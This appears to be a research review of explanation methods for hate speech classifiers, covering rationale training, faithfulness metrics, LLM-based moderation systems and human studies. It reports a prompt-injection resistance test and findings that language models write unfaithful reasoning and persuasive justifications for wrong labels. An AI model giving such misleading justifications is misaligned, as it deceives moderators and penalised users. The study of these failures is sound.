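Rationale-trained BERT, the most accurate classifier, had the lowest IoU F1, meaning its reasons matched people's reasons poorly. It had the worst sufficiency when its reasons were taken from attention weights but the best comprehensiveness when they were taken from LIME, so they were not clearly less faithful than those of weaker classifiers. These results only partly support the common claim that accurate models give poor explanations.

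Training on rationales raised each network's accuracy by only 0.8 points. It made BiRNN's highlights more like people's but made BERT's less like them. For the same BERT classifier, comprehensiveness fell when the researchers used attention for the explanations and rose when they used LIME. They had tuned the training for accuracy, so tuning it for explanations might have produced better ones.

### Has the gap closed?

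Researchers have since made attention match human rationales much more closely without making it more faithful. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a single set of BERT's attention weights to match the words annotators had marked. IoU F1 on HateXplain reached 0.539, more than four times that of the 2020 rationale-trained BERT. Comprehensiveness was 0.417, slightly lower than the 2020 model's, although sufficiency improved to −0.013. A negative sufficiency score means the classifier was more confident with only the highlighted words than with the whole post.

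When Eilertsen and colleagues raised the strength of this training from zero to its maximum, the highlights changed almost completely, with IoU F1 rising from 0.019 to 0.572, but classification performance stayed about the same. This is a reason to doubt that human-looking highlights are a sign of sound decisions. The other 143 sets of weights could still work much as they had before.

Muscato and colleagues then tried seven new variants of rationale training on HateXplain, some of which kept the annotators' disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. The highest comprehensiveness score among the seven was 0.428, below the 0.447 that ordinary BERT scored in 2020.

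The best evidence that rationale training can improve faithfulness comes from other data. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) collected rationales, in the form of marked words, for 16,830 posts in Hindi, Telugu and English. They trained two multilingual classifiers with and without these rationales and extracted the classifiers' reasons with two methods. Training with rationales raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.3 points, and raised comprehensiveness in all 12. For one classifier on English posts, comprehensiveness rose from 0.650 to 0.745 when LIME was used to extract the reasons.

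The size of these scores should be treated with some caution. The test hides the top five tokens, which could be most of a Telugu comment, since the average is 6.5 words. Almost any classifier would lose confidence after that. The system's final explanation also includes words chosen by a separate language model, Llama 3.1, which played no part in the classifier's decision. On Hindi, Llama labelled only 52% of posts correctly, but its highlighted words had a token F1 of 0.426, close to the full system's 0.434. A model can therefore highlight the words people would choose while classifying posts little better than chance.

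Accuracy is not a good guide to faithfulness either. *Understanding hate speech* (Arshad and Shahzad, 2024) introduced HateInsights, a dataset of about 11,800 Urdu posts with marked words. One classifier in the study reached 95% accuracy and another 84%, but with Integrated Gradients the more accurate one had lower comprehensiveness, 0.52 against 0.59. The choice of explanation method mattered more. For the 95% classifier, SHAP had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.74, but Integrated Gradients best matched the words people marked, with an IoU F1 of 0.68 against 0.49 for SHAP. The paper also treats a higher sufficiency score as better, the reverse of the usual reading, so its conclusions on that measure don't apply to the other studies.

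The same split appears in *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (July 2026), which trained RoBERTa classifiers on HateXplain, each with a different attribution method. Accuracy was 78% without rationales and 78% to 80% with them. Attention's highlights were closest to the human ones, with an IoU of 0.38, and deleting them lowered the classifier's probability by 0.60. Integrated Gradients had a lower IoU, 0.28, but a larger drop, 0.74, while LIME's drop was 0.26. The study doesn't report these figures for the classifier trained without rationales, so it can't show whether training with rationales made explanations more faithful.

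Accurate classifiers therefore still don't always give faithful explanations. Some methods now find words that do affect the score, and rationale training seems to help in some settings. But a platform can't infer from high accuracy or sensible-looking highlights that its own explanations are faithful. It would have to run the deletion test on its own classifier, with the attribution method it plans to use.

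Generating explanations also slows the classifier down. In the July study, it ran at 13.3 iterations per second without explanations, 7.0 with attention and 1.0 with Integrated Gradients. A platform that explains only flagged posts could probably still use the slower method.

### Does training on rationales reduce bias?

A classifier that has seen "Muslims" in many hateful posts may give a high score to any post that contains the word. Mathew and colleagues hoped that human rationales would teach it to look at the rest of the sentence. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a random toxic post (hateful or offensive) scores higher than a random normal one. They computed it in three ways for each group:

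- Subgroup AUC uses toxic and normal posts that all mention the group.
- BPSN AUC compares normal posts that mention the group with toxic posts that don't. A low value suggests that the group's name alone pushes scores up.
- BNSP AUC compares toxic posts that mention the group with normal posts that don't. A low value suggests missed attacks.

They then combined the ten groups' values *mₛ* with a mean that gives extra weight to the worst results:

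M = ( (1/10) Σ mₛ⁻⁵ )^(−1/5)

Rationale training improved all three bias measures for BERT: subgroup AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.807, BPSN from 0.709 to 0.745 and BNSP from 0.757 to 0.763. The paper reports an improvement on every bias measure, but its table shows BiRNN's BPSN falling from 0.662 to 0.636. Eilertsen and colleagues list the 0.636 figure as 0.691, which would be an increase, so the BERT result is safer to rely on.

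Eilertsen and colleagues' own method had mixed results. Compared with ordinary BERT, it raised BNSP to 0.835 but lowered subgroup AUC to 0.714. This may be because they trained attention only on hateful and offensive posts. Mathew and colleagues also trained it on normal posts, with equal weight on every word as the target, which could teach a classifier not to fixate on a group's name.

The July study reports false positive rates, which are easier to interpret. Among test posts that mention an identity group, the rate fell from 33.4% to 26.9% with rationale training. For posts about Muslims it fell from 44.1% to 32.4%. It stayed the same for posts about Jewish and LGBT people, and rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%, for posts about African people. These group results rest on too few posts to show that rationale training reduces bias against any particular group. The published rates imply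 that wrong flags fell from 15 to 11 among only 34 normal posts that mention Muslims, and rose by one among 54 normal posts in the African category.

Explanations can also be worse for some groups than for others. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) ranked the words in HateXplain posts by Integrated Gradients and measured how well the ranking matched the words people had marked. With BERT, the match was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding rationales to the training of a RoBERTa classifier improved the average match from 0.55 to 0.58 but barely narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups, from 0.058 to 0.052.

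Adversarial training did narrow the gap. A second network learns to predict the target group from the classifier's internal representation, and the classifier learns to make that prediction fail. This training cut the gap to 0.036 without rationales and to 0.030 with them. Talukdar and colleagues warn that the result concerns only plausibility. Highlights can look equally sensible for every group and still misrepresent the classifier's reasons.

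### Meaning that no single word carries

The reason for a label often doesn't lie in particular words, though all these methods assume it does. One HateXplain post claims that letting refugees into a country "is like allowing rabid foxes into your chicken coop". Annotators sensibly marked "allowing", "refugees", "rabid", "foxes" and "nation", but those words alone don't show that the post compares refugees to diseased animals. The same highlights would fit a post that condemned the comparison.

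Rationale training didn't solve this for the classifier either. Eilertsen and colleagues show that it moved attention onto the right words, those of the metaphor, and raised the probability of the correct label, "hate speech", from 7% to 39%. The classifier still chose "offensive", at 60%.

Highlights are more informative about cruder errors. *Beyond Accuracy*, the March 2026 study of a RoBERTa classifier trained on news comments, examines which words SHAP and Integrated Gradients highlight when the classifier is wrong. In false positives, the weight tended to fall on a single trigger word, such as a political term or a swear word, which an engineer could act on. In missed comments, where the toxicity was indirect, the weight was faint and spread over too many words to be much help. The study relies on selected examples, so it doesn't show how common either pattern is.

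A sentence such as "The post compares refugees to diseased animals" states the reason directly, and Muscato and colleagues suggest that such free text may often be a richer explanation than marked words. But it is harder to check, because deleting "rabid foxes" would show whether those words affected the score, but not whether the classifier treated them as a comparison. A tester would have to rewrite the post, for example by keeping "rabid foxes" but removing the link to refugees, and see whether the score fell. Someone has to write such variants for each post, and each variant may also change the tone or length.

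Rehman and colleagues couldn't calculate comprehensiveness or sufficiency for the language models they prompted, because the answers came without probabilities. A tester could still count how often rewriting a post changes its label, but would miss shifts in probability too small to change the label. And if a separate model writes the explanation, as in a classify-then-explain pipeline, even a successful test shows only that the explanation happened to fit the classifier on that post.

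## Explain the Flag and gpt-oss-safeguard: two ways to build the second stage

A language model's explanation of another model's flag is only a guess at what caused it. Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by using the language model to help make the decision. Explain the Flag, by Liartis and colleagues, does this by combining a language model with lists of derogatory words. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons from a written rule to a verdict. Either system could replace the explainer that follows a fast classifier.

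### Building the word lists

The lists in *Explain the Flag* come from Wiktionary, a dictionary whose volunteer editors tag some entries as derogatory, offensive or vulgar. Liartis and colleagues downloaded 11,310 English, 3,749 French and 965 Greek terms with these tags. They then removed general insults, which don't demean any particular group, leaving 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek terms.

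People filtered the Greek terms by hand. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, did most of the filtering for English and French. Claude also turned each term's dictionary definitions into a short description of when the word is derogatory or harmless. Two legal experts checked every Greek entry but only a tenth of the English and French ones. They were satisfied with more than 90% of that sample, and most of the rest needed only minor corrections.

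The lists cover more than many platforms' rules do. About one English entry in five is tagged for political affiliation, which Meta's policy does not protect. A platform with a narrower rule would have to remove these entries, or its users would receive explanations based on a rule it doesn't have.

### Two searches and one explanation

The system searches each post in two ways. The word-list search reduces every word to its dictionary form before comparing it with the list, so that it also finds plurals and words with other endings. If two matches overlap, it keeps the longer one.

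A match doesn't settle much. The Greek word *adelfí* means "sister" or "nun", but it is also a slur for gay men. The software therefore sends the language model the post, the matched term and its description, and asks for four things in order:

1. Decide which meaning of the term the post uses. If this is hard to tell, assume a harmless one.
2. Consider both the hateful and the neutral reading.
3. Write "Hateful" or "Non hateful".
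4. Explain the judgement in under 100 words, using the wording of the description.

An earlier prompt without the reasoning steps tended to flag every occurrence of a listed word.

In the other search, the language model reads the post without a list and looks for attacks on people based on any of 12 characteristics. One of the paper's examples calls for a man's arrest because "he's a Muslim, so he's a terrorist". Only this search could catch it, because it contains no derogatory term. Both prompts tell the model to give quoted hate speech little or no weight. Liartis and colleagues added this instruction after early versions flagged news headlines, and it seemed to solve the problem in their small checks. Quotations were also a common source of false positives in the Twitter audit.

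A post passes only if neither search flags it. If only one flags it, the user gets that search's explanation. If both flag it, another call to the language model merges the two explanations into one paragraph and removes repetition.

The two searches apply slightly different rules. Under the prompt for the search without a list, slurs count only when they are aimed at someone because of their identity. The word-list search has no such limit, and Liartis and colleagues consider "don't be such a sissy" derogatory even between friends, because it perpetuates a stereotype about gay people. Since either search can flag a post, a post can be flagged under the broader rule even if it doesn't meet the narrower one.

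This design also requires a lot of computation. The search without a list needs a language model call for every post, and each matched term needs another. A large platform would probably run it only on posts that a less computationally demanding classifier had already selected.

### What the human study compared

Eighteen volunteers from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety labelled 1,600 tweets: 600 in English, 400 in French and 600 in Greek. Three people labelled each tweet as hate speech, not hate speech or unsure. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, so the precision figures would not carry over to a live platform.

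Explain the Flag tested its system with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and with two open 8-billion-parameter models based on Llama, because the standard Llama model refused too many of the texts. The baseline was the search without a word list, since many language model detectors work that way. The volunteers also rated the full system's explanations from 1 to 5 for content and fluency.

| Language | Model | F1 without word list | F1 of full system | Content rating | Fluency rating |
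|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Claude | 0.84 | 0.90 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| English | Llama-based | 0.82 | 0.82 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| French | Claude | 0.91 | 0.93 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| French | Llama-based | 0.67 | 0.81 | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Greek | Claude | 0.81 | 0.83 | 3.35 | 4.12 |
| Greek | Llama-based | 0.80 | 0.84 | 3.19 | 4.04 |

The word list helped most with the small French model, whose recall without it was only 53%. Claude's gains were smaller and depended partly on tweets that the annotators disagreed about. When the researchers counted only the tweets on which all three annotators agreed, Claude's gain in English fell from six points to three, and in Greek the full system scored slightly below the baseline, at 0.84 against 0.85.

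On its own, the word-list search with Claude found only about 30% of the hateful tweets, though it was rarely wrong in English or French. Liartis and colleagues argue that average scores understate the list's value because it helps most with rare and new slurs. That is plausible, but they did not test such slurs separately, and the list can't help with a slur until Wiktionary has an entry for it.

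The explanation ratings are weaker evidence than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes "high-quality explanations, outperforming LLM-only baselines", but the study compared the system with a baseline only on detection. Nobody rated explanations from the same models without the word list, so the study can't show whether the list improves the explanations.

The Greek results are more informative. With Claude, a quarter of the Greek flags were wrong, and the explanations were rated 1.1 points lower than in French for content but only about half a point lower for fluency. Liartis and colleagues attribute much of the difference to explanations of wrong flags, which stayed readable but often added irrelevant details to support the verdict. Some annotators also commented that explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. The annotators knew the subject and had labelled tweets from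 the same collection, so a user whose post has just been removed would probably find it harder to notice when a fluent explanation is weak.

### A model that reads the rule

An ordinary classifier learns from labelled posts without being given the rule itself, so changing the rule usually means new labels and new training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that instead takes a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. Anyone can download the model, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

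A platform that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can change a rule by editing the policy text in the prompt. For example, when Meta stopped listing "thieves" among its most severe allegations, a platform with the same policy could have made that change by deleting the word. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced a set of policies written as prompts for the existing gpt-oss-safeguard model.

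OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. According to OpenAI, this taught the model to reason about how the policy leads to a judgement. But rewarding the right judgement doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning accurately describes how the model reached it.

In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content that may be relevant, and Safety Reasoner checks only that content. The classifiers therefore need high recall. In some cases the check runs in the background so that users don't have to wait for it.

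The same arrangement could work for hate speech. Suppose a million posts include 3,000 hateful ones, and a small classifier catches 95% of those but also selects 10% of the harmless posts. The slower model would receive 102,550 posts, of which fewer than 3% are hateful. If it then confirmed 90% of the hateful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, the system would flag 2,565 posts correctly and 1,994 wrongly. Its precision would be 56% and its recall 86%, compared with 19% and 80% for the single classifier in the worked example. The rates are invented, but they show that high recall requires the slower model to read many more posts, about one in ten compared with one in 81 for the explainer in the worked example.

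OpenAI gives no cost per post, but it reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing in some recent launches. In these launches, the company starts with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks.

### Accuracy, and the missing comparison

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results from three tests. One gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if every verdict is right. This measure is demanding, because a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time, if its errors were independent. The other two tests use public datasets, one of them made up of messages to a chatbot.

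| Model | All policies correct | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The extra training clearly helped when the models had to apply several policies at once. Both safeguard models beat the ordinary gpt-oss models by more than 11 points on that task, but the differences on the public datasets were small. The 120-billion-parameter version was hardly better than the 20-billion one, so a platform might as well use the cheaper model.

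The table doesn't include a dedicated classifier. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, but it gives no figures. It also reports no separate classification score for hate speech, and its tests in 14 languages measured how well the models answer exam questions, not how well they moderate.

*BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, offers a rough substitute. In a category labelled HS, apparently for hate speech, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 71.2%, compared with 76.0% for OpenAI's dedicated moderation classifier and 85.0% for Qwen3Guard, a language model trained as a safety filter. These scores are uncertain by about eight points either way, so only the gap between gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard is likely to be more than chance. Qwen3Guard also ran in its strict setting, which probably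 flags more harmless text.

A model doesn't need to be large to apply a written policy. *CoPE* (2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that reached an F1 of 91% on its developers' own hate speech test, compared with 87% for the much larger but now outdated GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had higher precision, at 97% compared with 89%. Hate speech is rare on a live platform and false positives accumulate, so GPT-4o might be the better choice there despite its lower F1.

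### OpenAI's warning about the reasoning

In its product announcement, OpenAI tells developers that they can review the model's reasoning "to understand how the model is reaching its decisions". In the technical report, however, it warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning text directly because it wants such text to remain useful for monitoring models.

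A platform therefore shouldn't paste this reasoning into a notice to a user, since it might cite a rule that doesn't exist. It would be safer to ask the model to quote one line from the policy and the words in the post that break it. Ordinary software could then check that both quotations are exact. This would catch invented rules, though it wouldn't prove that the quoted passages caused the verdict.

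Manipulation is another concern. In one test, a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. This matters for moderation because some people will write posts designed to get past the model, though OpenAI considers the result less important because it intends the model for internal use, not for chatting with the public. The test used a chat setting, so the rate for posts could be quite different.

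### Systems in which reasons come before the label

Some researchers have tried to connect the reasons and the verdict more closely. *TARGE* (Hashir et al., 2025) uses the language model Mistral-7B to extract words and phrases that seem relevant, then gives them to a classifier along with the post. It reached 77.0% accuracy on HateXplain, compared with 69.8% for the 2020 BERT model trained on rationales.

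That comparison may make TARGE look better than it is. The paper describes training with a two-label loss, while the older result comes from choosing among three labels. The system also compares Mistral's phrases with those that people marked, and prompts Mistral again if they differ too much. If the researchers did this for the test posts, the classifier had help from human annotations that it wouldn't have for a new post. The classifier also reads the whole post along with the phrases, so it could reach its verdict without using the phrases.

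*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) replaces the question of whether a post is hate speech with ten narrower ones, such as whether the post uses a slur, whether it threatens harm and whether the writer endorses the message or is only quoting it. A language model answers each question in a separate call. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no branches learned from labelled posts, then turns the ten answers into a verdict.

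With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the checklist reached an AUC of 0.802 on HateXplain, compared with 0.625 for a direct question, even though the tree was trained on other datasets. This is better than the result Paschalides and colleagues got when they split the question, possibly because the tree learns how much weight to give each answer, so a single wrong answer is less likely to clear a hateful post. The checklist took about 1.2 seconds per post on one graphics card. Fine-tuning the same kind of model usually gave better results than the checklist on posts from the dataset used for training.

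*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) trains a language model on its own explanations. For each labelled post, the model writes an explanation for the correct label and one for each wrong label. Further training teaches it to prefer the explanation for the correct label. With 6% of HateXplain's training data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached a macro-F1 of 0.64. The same model reached 0.72 when trained on all the data without explanations, so the method saves labelling work but doesn't match full training on this dataset.

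### Justifications and causes

All these designs try to avoid the central weakness of the classify-then-explain pipeline, which is that the explanation may not match the classifier's reason for flagging a post. For example, the invented classifier seemed to react to the pattern "those … should all" in a post that called migrants vermin. An explainer would probably write that the post compares migrants to vermin, which the rule forbids. This is true and a good reason to remove the post, but it isn't why the classifier flagged it.

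A more capable explainer would not solve this, because it would still receive only the post and the label. Engineers could add the words that most affected the classifier's score to the prompt. This would give the explainer some evidence about what caused the label, but that evidence would be only as reliable as the attribution method used to identify the words. The explainer might also give a plausible but wrong account of why those words mattered.

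The training method in *SMARTER* relies on how readily language models justify wrong labels, which Nghiem and colleagues call a "sycophantic tendency". From 100 HateXplain posts, they got 200 explanations for labels they knew to be wrong. After training, they asked another language model whether each explanation supported its label. On HateXplain, 97.5% of the Llama model's explanations did. Since the model's macro-F1 was only about 0.64, many of those labels must have been wrong, and most of the wrong ones must have had supporting explanations. The fact that an explanation supports its label is therefore almost no evidence that the label is right.

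### Does the user need the cause?

A defender of the pipeline could reply that users need a justification for the decision, and only engineers need to know what caused it. Someone whose post was removed wants to know which rule it broke. Similarly, an appeal court examines whether a judge's written reasons support the ruling in law, without asking what first led the judge to it.

This is fairly convincing for a single notice. A true account of the cause might even be less useful to the post's author, as the checklist system shows. Girón and colleagues found that the questions about dehumanisation, threats and slurs had the most influence on the decision trees. The question about whether the post targets a protected group had little, probably because the other answers already imply that it does. In one of their examples, the path to a verdict of hate speech goes through a slur, the writer's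 endorsement, the absence of a threat, dehumanising language and the absence of scapegoating, but never reaches the question about a protected group. That path records exactly how the tree used the answers, but a notice based on it would not mention the targeting of a protected group, which separates hate speech from other abuse.

The comparison with courts also shows where the reply fails. A judge who can't find legal grounds for a ruling is supposed to rule the other way. An explainer instructed to justify every flag can't reverse the decision, so someone whose harmless post was flagged receives an argument for a groundless decision.

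Justifications also can't reveal selective enforcement. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rule by attacking one religious group and another 1,000 by attacking a different one, and the classifier flags 800 of the first set and 400 of the second. All 1,200 flagged posts could get a correct justification, but only a comparison of error rates would show that the classifier misses three times as many attacks on the second group. Good justifications can help users understand the rule, but they are poor evidence that a platform applies it equally.

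### Can a model explain its own decision?

A better solution is to let the second model overturn the flag. It then explains its own decision, and it can clear a harmless post without first writing an argument against it. This is the strongest case for systems like gpt-oss-safeguard, and the gain in precision would be worthwhile even if nobody read the explanations.

The explanation could show a user why the second model confirmed the flag, but it would still not show why the classifier flagged this post and did not flag a similar one.

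The prompt partly determines how closely the explanation reflects the second model's decision. In *Explain the Flag*, the prompt for the search without a word list requires the model to state its decision before its explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the decision. The word-list prompt has the model reason first but doesn't allow it to mention those steps in the explanation. When both searches flag a post, the user reads a merged text produced by another model call. Liartis and colleagues asked annotators how well an explanation reflects why a text is hate speech, which measures whether the explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful to the model's decision.

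gpt-oss-safeguard writes its reasoning before the verdict, so the reasoning can affect the result. It can still leave out something that mattered. Wang and Song's experiment, in which one model excused wording about women that it classed as an attack when the target was another group, is good evidence that stated reasons do this. Unless the answers varied by chance, the group itself affected the verdict, but the stated reason didn't mention it. The experiment tested only short reasons, so it doesn't show how often longer reasoning has the same problem.

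Neither Liartis and colleagues nor OpenAI tested whether the reasons their systems give are the ones that determine the verdicts. A useful test for a model that reads a policy would be to change the policy and leave the post alone. Meta's current rule allows "refugees are thieves". If a tester adds "thieves" to the Tier 1 allegations, from which refugees are protected, the verdict should change. If the model calls the post a violation under both versions and cites the policy each time, the cited policy isn't determining the verdict.

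A platform's model might not pass this test. Paschalides and colleagues found that adding the right definition of hate speech made results significantly worse as often as it made them better. The test needs only the model's verdicts, so outside researchers could run it on gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download. They could also run it on a platform's own model if the platform let them submit posts and edit the policy.

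## Experiments with people who judge posts with an explanation beside them

An explanation that supports a wrong flag does little damage if the moderator can tell that the flag is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people can do this by asking them to judge posts with an explanation beside each one. In the experiment that most resembles a classify-then-explain pipeline, people's judgements moved towards whichever label the explanation supported. Other experiments found benefits, mostly with explanations that people had written or checked.

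### Arguments for the right label and the wrong one

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) used 100 tweets from HateXplain in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. The dataset's annotators had labelled 50 of them hateful and 50 normal by majority vote. The vote was two to one for half of each group, which means many of the tweets were hard to judge.

The team gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, the prompt "Please explain why this tweet is hateful" and then the same prompt with "non-hateful", whatever the tweet's real label. A second version of each prompt added "Let's think step-by-step", which produced longer arguments. The team also used a prompt that asked only for the tweet's context, without mentioning hate.

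Then 2,400 crowdworkers in the United States rated the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful) in three rounds, with different people in each. The first group saw only the tweets, the second saw one argument with each tweet, and the third saw either both arguments or the context with each tweet. Three people rated each combination.

| Explanation shown | Normal tweets | Hateful tweets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
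| None | 3.16 | 3.96 | 0.80 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 | 0.30 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 | 0.84 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 | 0.83 |
| Why it is hateful, step by step | 3.25 | 4.39 | 1.14 |
| Why it is not hateful, step by step | 2.69 | 3.81 | 1.12 |
| Both, step by step | 3.13 | 4.11 | 0.98 |
| Context only | 2.82 | 4.05 | 1.23 |

On normal tweets, the short argument for "hateful" raised the mean rating by about half a point, and the opposite argument lowered it by almost as much. Showing both arguments left the rating roughly unchanged.

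The gap between the two columns matters most to a platform because it measures how well people told hateful tweets from normal ones. The short argument for "hateful" cut the gap from 0.80 to 0.30, mainly by raising the ratings of normal tweets. Ratings of hateful tweets were already high and hardly changed. The step-by-step version instead raised the ratings of hateful tweets and barely moved those of normal ones, possibly because a long argument for a wrong label gives readers more chances to notice a mistake.

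Raters did not seem to know how much the arguments affected them. They gave the short "not hateful" arguments about hateful tweets only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness, yet they rated those tweets 0.39 points less hateful than the first group had. For normal tweets, they found the wrong argument (3.37) more persuasive than the right one (3.03). Wang and colleagues point out that some of the normal tweets contain slurs or swear words, which makes it harder to argue that they are harmless.

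In one normal tweet, a user told Twitter to ban Nazis before worrying about the user's own posts. Three raters who saw no explanation gave the tweet 2, 2 and 4. GPT-3 generated an argument that the tweet was hateful because it "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology", and the three people who read that argument gave the tweet 4, 1 and 4.

### What the 20% figure measures

Wang and colleagues report that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. For each tweet, they counted ratings of 1 and 2 as "not hateful" and ratings of 4 and 5 as "hateful", and took the majority of the three ratings. They don't explain how they treated ratings of 3. They counted the tweet as misclassified if this majority differed from the first round's. They were therefore comparing people's judgments with those of three other crowdworkers, not with the HateXplain label, so some of the misclassifications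 could have been corrections.

Two panels of three people will often disagree by chance. If each rater has an 80% chance of giving a tweet the label most people would give it, a panel of three will reach that label about 90% of the time. Two such panels would then disagree on about 19% of tweets, even if neither had read an explanation. The study didn't include a second panel without explanations, which would have shown how much of the 20% was due to chance.

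The mean ratings are better evidence, because each one averages about 150 ratings and comparing the two opposing arguments doesn't involve the first round. On normal tweets, the short arguments produced means of 3.64 and 2.73 on a five-point scale, a gap that is hard to attribute to a few unusual raters.

### How close this is to a real pipeline

The prompt for the "hateful" arguments is nearly the same as the one a platform would give an explainer that is only allowed to justify flags. In the worked example, four of every five flagged posts were harmless, so most of the arguments moderators read would be of the kind that raised the ratings of normal tweets from 3.16 to 3.64.

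Professional moderators might resist these arguments better than crowdworkers did. They have a detailed policy instead of the one-sentence definition the crowdworkers were given, and they may learn from experience that many flags are wrong. But they also have less time per post. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers anchored on a language model's suggestions when they labelled deliberately ambiguous text, but left open whether experts would anchor less.

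### Do people notice a bad explanation?

*Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed fifteen AI researchers. They first rated how useful and how trustworthy they would find a system that explained its labels, compared with one that gave only the label. They then had an hour to read explanations of posts from a sample of 70, and answered the same questions again. Their ratings fell by 47.78% for usefulness and 64.32% for trustworthiness.

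The percentages come from only 15 people, so they are much less precise than they appear. Participants gave the first ratings to a system they had only imagined, and the survey had no control group. The explanations came from three small models (the base versions of FLAN-T5, FLAN-Alpaca and mT0) and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. All four were weak by 2024 standards, so the survey is poor evidence of what a current model would write.

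If the explanations were bad, participants were right to trust them less, so the fall in trust may be a good sign. But participants had help that a moderator would not have, because they saw a reference explanation for each post before rating the models' explanations against it. They rejected 38.55% of the references, so these were not very good either.

Specialists in hate speech also seem able to spot weak explanations, since Liartis and colleagues' annotators rated the content of explanations lower when the flag was wrong. But Wang and colleagues' crowdworkers, who had no reference and no special knowledge, preferred the wrong argument when the tweet was normal.

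Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked 15 participants which type of error was most common. Four named faulty logic, such as contradictions, three named vagueness, and two named cultural bias, such as stereotypes about the group that a post attacks. When asked what makes a good explanation, 11 chose coherence with human reasoning and only three chose coherence with the model's reasoning. If moderators share this preference, a platform that chooses its explainer by asking them what they like will get plausible explanations that may not be faithful to the model's reasoning.

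### Tagged words and the speed of professional moderators

The best evidence from working moderators comes from Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. They recruited 25 moderators from Snapchat, a messaging and social media app. Each one judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings:

- the post alone
- the post with a general paragraph from the policy that it supposedly broke
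- the post with the relevant words tagged

For example, the tags in "immigrants are parasites" mark "immigrants" as both the target and a reference to a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

The moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post when they saw the post alone. Tags saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the policy paragraph made no difference. Experienced moderators already know the policy, and 23 of the 25 said that they ignored the paragraph or read it only when in doubt. Fifteen said that they used the tags consistently, and 21 preferred the setting with tags to the others.

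A saving of 7.4% is useful but modest. In the Twitter simulation, it would reduce the cost of preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech from 7.9% to about 7.3% of revenue. Nine moderators became significantly faster with tags, 13 showed no significant change and three became slower. All three had started with the tagged posts, and Calabrese and colleagues suspect they were still getting used to the material. Almost half of the moderators said the posts differed from those they usually review.

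The tags did not make the moderators less accurate, even though some were wrong. In each setting, 10% of the posts did not break the rules but came with an explanation of why they did, and another 10% broke the rules but came with a wrong explanation. Calabrese and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy on either kind of post. One harmless post read, "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The correct tags marked "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult, but the false explanation left that tag out, so the post looked like an attack on women.

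This is the most encouraging result for explanations, but the conditions were favourable. People wrote the tags, because the best available model produced correct ones only about half the time. Also, 90% of the posts broke the rules, so a moderator who trusted every flag would usually have been right. At the 19% precision in the worked example, that moderator would be wrong 81% of the time. The experiment can't show whether moderators would still catch the errors if most of the explanations they read were wrong.

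### Implied stereotypes and intent tags

An explanation might help a moderator understand a hateful post that contains no hateful words. *BiasX* (2023) tested this with 454 crowdworkers, who each judged the same 30 posts. Ten of the posts were easy, and a classifier had got the other 20 wrong. Of those 20, ten were subtly toxic and ten were harmless but looked toxic, such as complaints full of swear words.

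There were four groups of workers. One had no help, and another saw only the name of the group that the post supposedly targeted. The other two saw a short statement that explained either which stereotype the post implied or why it was harmless. Experts wrote the statements for one of these two groups, and GPT-3.5 wrote them for the other.

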